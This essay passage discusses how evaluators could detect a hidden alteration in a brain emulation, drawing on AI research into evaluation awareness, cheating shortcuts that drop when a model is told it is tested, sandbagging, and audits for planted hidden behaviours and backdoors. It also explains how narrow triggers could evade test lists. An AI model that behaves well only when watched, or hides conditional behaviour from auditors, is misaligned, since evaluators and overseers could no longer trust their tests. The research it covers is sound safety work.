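Newer models may behave better when they are told they are being tested, which is the change people usually fear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a quick experiment, which they call tentative. They took a task that offered an easy way to cheat and added one line that said it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7 per cent of runs with the line and 34 per cent without it. The line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 53 per cent of runs with it and 57 per cent without.

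Anthropic has tried to measure test awareness by reading a model's internal activity during audits. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes these figures from Anthropic's system card and criticises the company for not saying how the awareness changed the choices. Anthropic also accepts that its models may notice tests more often than researchers can detect, according to *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari).

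An emulation would probably spot tests more easily than a language model does. It would remember the original preparing for them and know that its future depended on the results. Even a faithful emulation might behave better when it suspects a test, so this difference in behavior doesn't prove that the emulation was altered.

### Testing the choices that matter

Evaluators can do much better than random sampling by concentrating on decisions where a change would do the most harm. For the lawyer's emulation, these might include votes on its builder, large payments, access to patients' records and anything that affects who controls the emulation. If it always votes in its builder's favor, a few well-disguised trials of such votes would reveal the pattern.

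Suppose evaluators list 100 kinds of high-stakes decision. For any one kind, they need about 300 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. To have the same confidence in all 100 bounds at once, they need about 760 such trials of each kind under the Bonferroni correction. The total is 76,000, still far fewer than 30 million.

This approach covers only the kinds of decision on the list. An editor could also make the condition narrower than any item on it, such as a tied vote on the builder while the chair is absent. Twenty-four independent yes-or-no details define nearly 17 million situations, too many for evaluators to test. Evaluators can still make an editor's task harder by keeping the list secret and having several people with different suspicions write it.

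### Long observation

Ordinary life supplies combinations of details that no evaluator would think of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company let some staff use a model built for long tasks, it saw kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. It paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. An emulation could similarly spend its first years working under supervision, where most situations would be real and so would contain no signs of having been staged as tests.

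But observation is slow. If the health board takes ten important votes a year, four years of faithful voting show only that the failure rate is below about 7 per cent. The vote that would expose the alteration may not come up in that time, and when it does, the first failure will affect a real decision. The board could limit the damage by requiring a second signature on any decision that benefits the builder. This rule works even if nobody finds the alteration, but someone has to foresee which decisions need a second signature.

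### Looking inside

Whatever makes the emulation side with its builder must be present in the model even when no vote is taking place, so in principle evaluators could find it by inspecting the model. Researchers practise this on language models in which they have planted hidden behaviour.

Audits of AI models for hidden behaviour have had mixed results. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites two exercises from 2025. In one, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. In the other, auditors who could see only the models' answers failed to identify which models were underperforming on purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator that could only converse with a model found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. The best extra tool, which got the model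 to continue many varied pieces of text, raised this to 58 per cent. On the hardest type of model, the success rate averaged 22 per cent across all tools.

Tools that read or changed a model's internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools, and one of them lowered the success rate to 22 per cent by making models produce false confessions. The investigator was a fairly small model, so a stronger one might do better. But an attempt counted as a success if any of ten guesses was right. Every model had also been altered, so the figures don't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag an unaltered one.

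One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles the lawyer's vote. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary conversation rarely revealed this, and tools that inspect internal activity did not help. Asking the model to write the user's side of a conversation worked better. The model invented users who claimed to work for Anthropic, and the investigator followed up this hint and identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the four types of model. This method probably exposed traces of the training data, which an edited brain model might not contain.

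Two newer methods look for hidden behaviour without needing to know the condition that triggers it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model on examples that openly show a suspected behaviour, while letting only a small share of its parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour in some circumstances learns to show it in all circumstances faster than a model without it. The method distinguished five altered models from their unaltered counterparts, which ten prompting techniques had failed to do. The auditor still has to guess the behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

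*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) also describes a way to look for a hidden behaviour without guessing what it is. The method trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two still differ. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort only to people who sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. For this model, the method ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they looked, and the top ten scored 0.74, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.01. For a model that reacted only to one exact string of characters, the score was 0.34. The method depends on having some prompts that come close to the hidden condition.

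Haselhorst and colleagues also note that hidden conditional behaviour can survive later training, including training meant to remove it. Theoretical computer scientists have proved that in some cases no efficient test can find such behaviour. Nobody has shown either result for a brain model.

### Are brains harder to inspect?

These methods would be harder to use on an emulation in several respects. Kane and colleagues' method would mean training a copy of the lawyer to be corrupt to see how fast the copy learned. The method doesn't require a clean model, because it can compare how easily one model learns different behaviours. Evaluators could therefore check whether the emulation learns to favour its builder more easily than another company, but the original lawyer might have shown the same difference. Haselhorst and colleagues' method does require a clean model, and no second, trusted emulation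 of her exists. Researchers practise on altered AI models, but evaluators couldn't easily justify practising on altered people. Even the AI results may be too encouraging, since Sheshadri and colleagues warn that short, narrow training may leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops more diffusely.

Unlike a language model, a brain emulation can be checked against images of the original tissue, which record how the brain was wired before anyone could edit the model. If the builders keep these images, a second team could use different software to rebuild parts of the brain and compare the two versions connection by connection. Unlike a comparison of behaviour, this doesn't require the rare situation to occur. Any connection that appears in the emulation but not in the tissue would need an explanation, whatever it does.

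The check is weakest for connection strengths, which the images don't show exactly. An editor could alter behaviour by changing only those strengths. Two honest teams would estimate many of them differently, so evaluators would have to find the alteration among many innocent differences. They would do better to look for differences that all push behaviour in one direction, such as towards favouring the builder, but they would need to know what the connections do.
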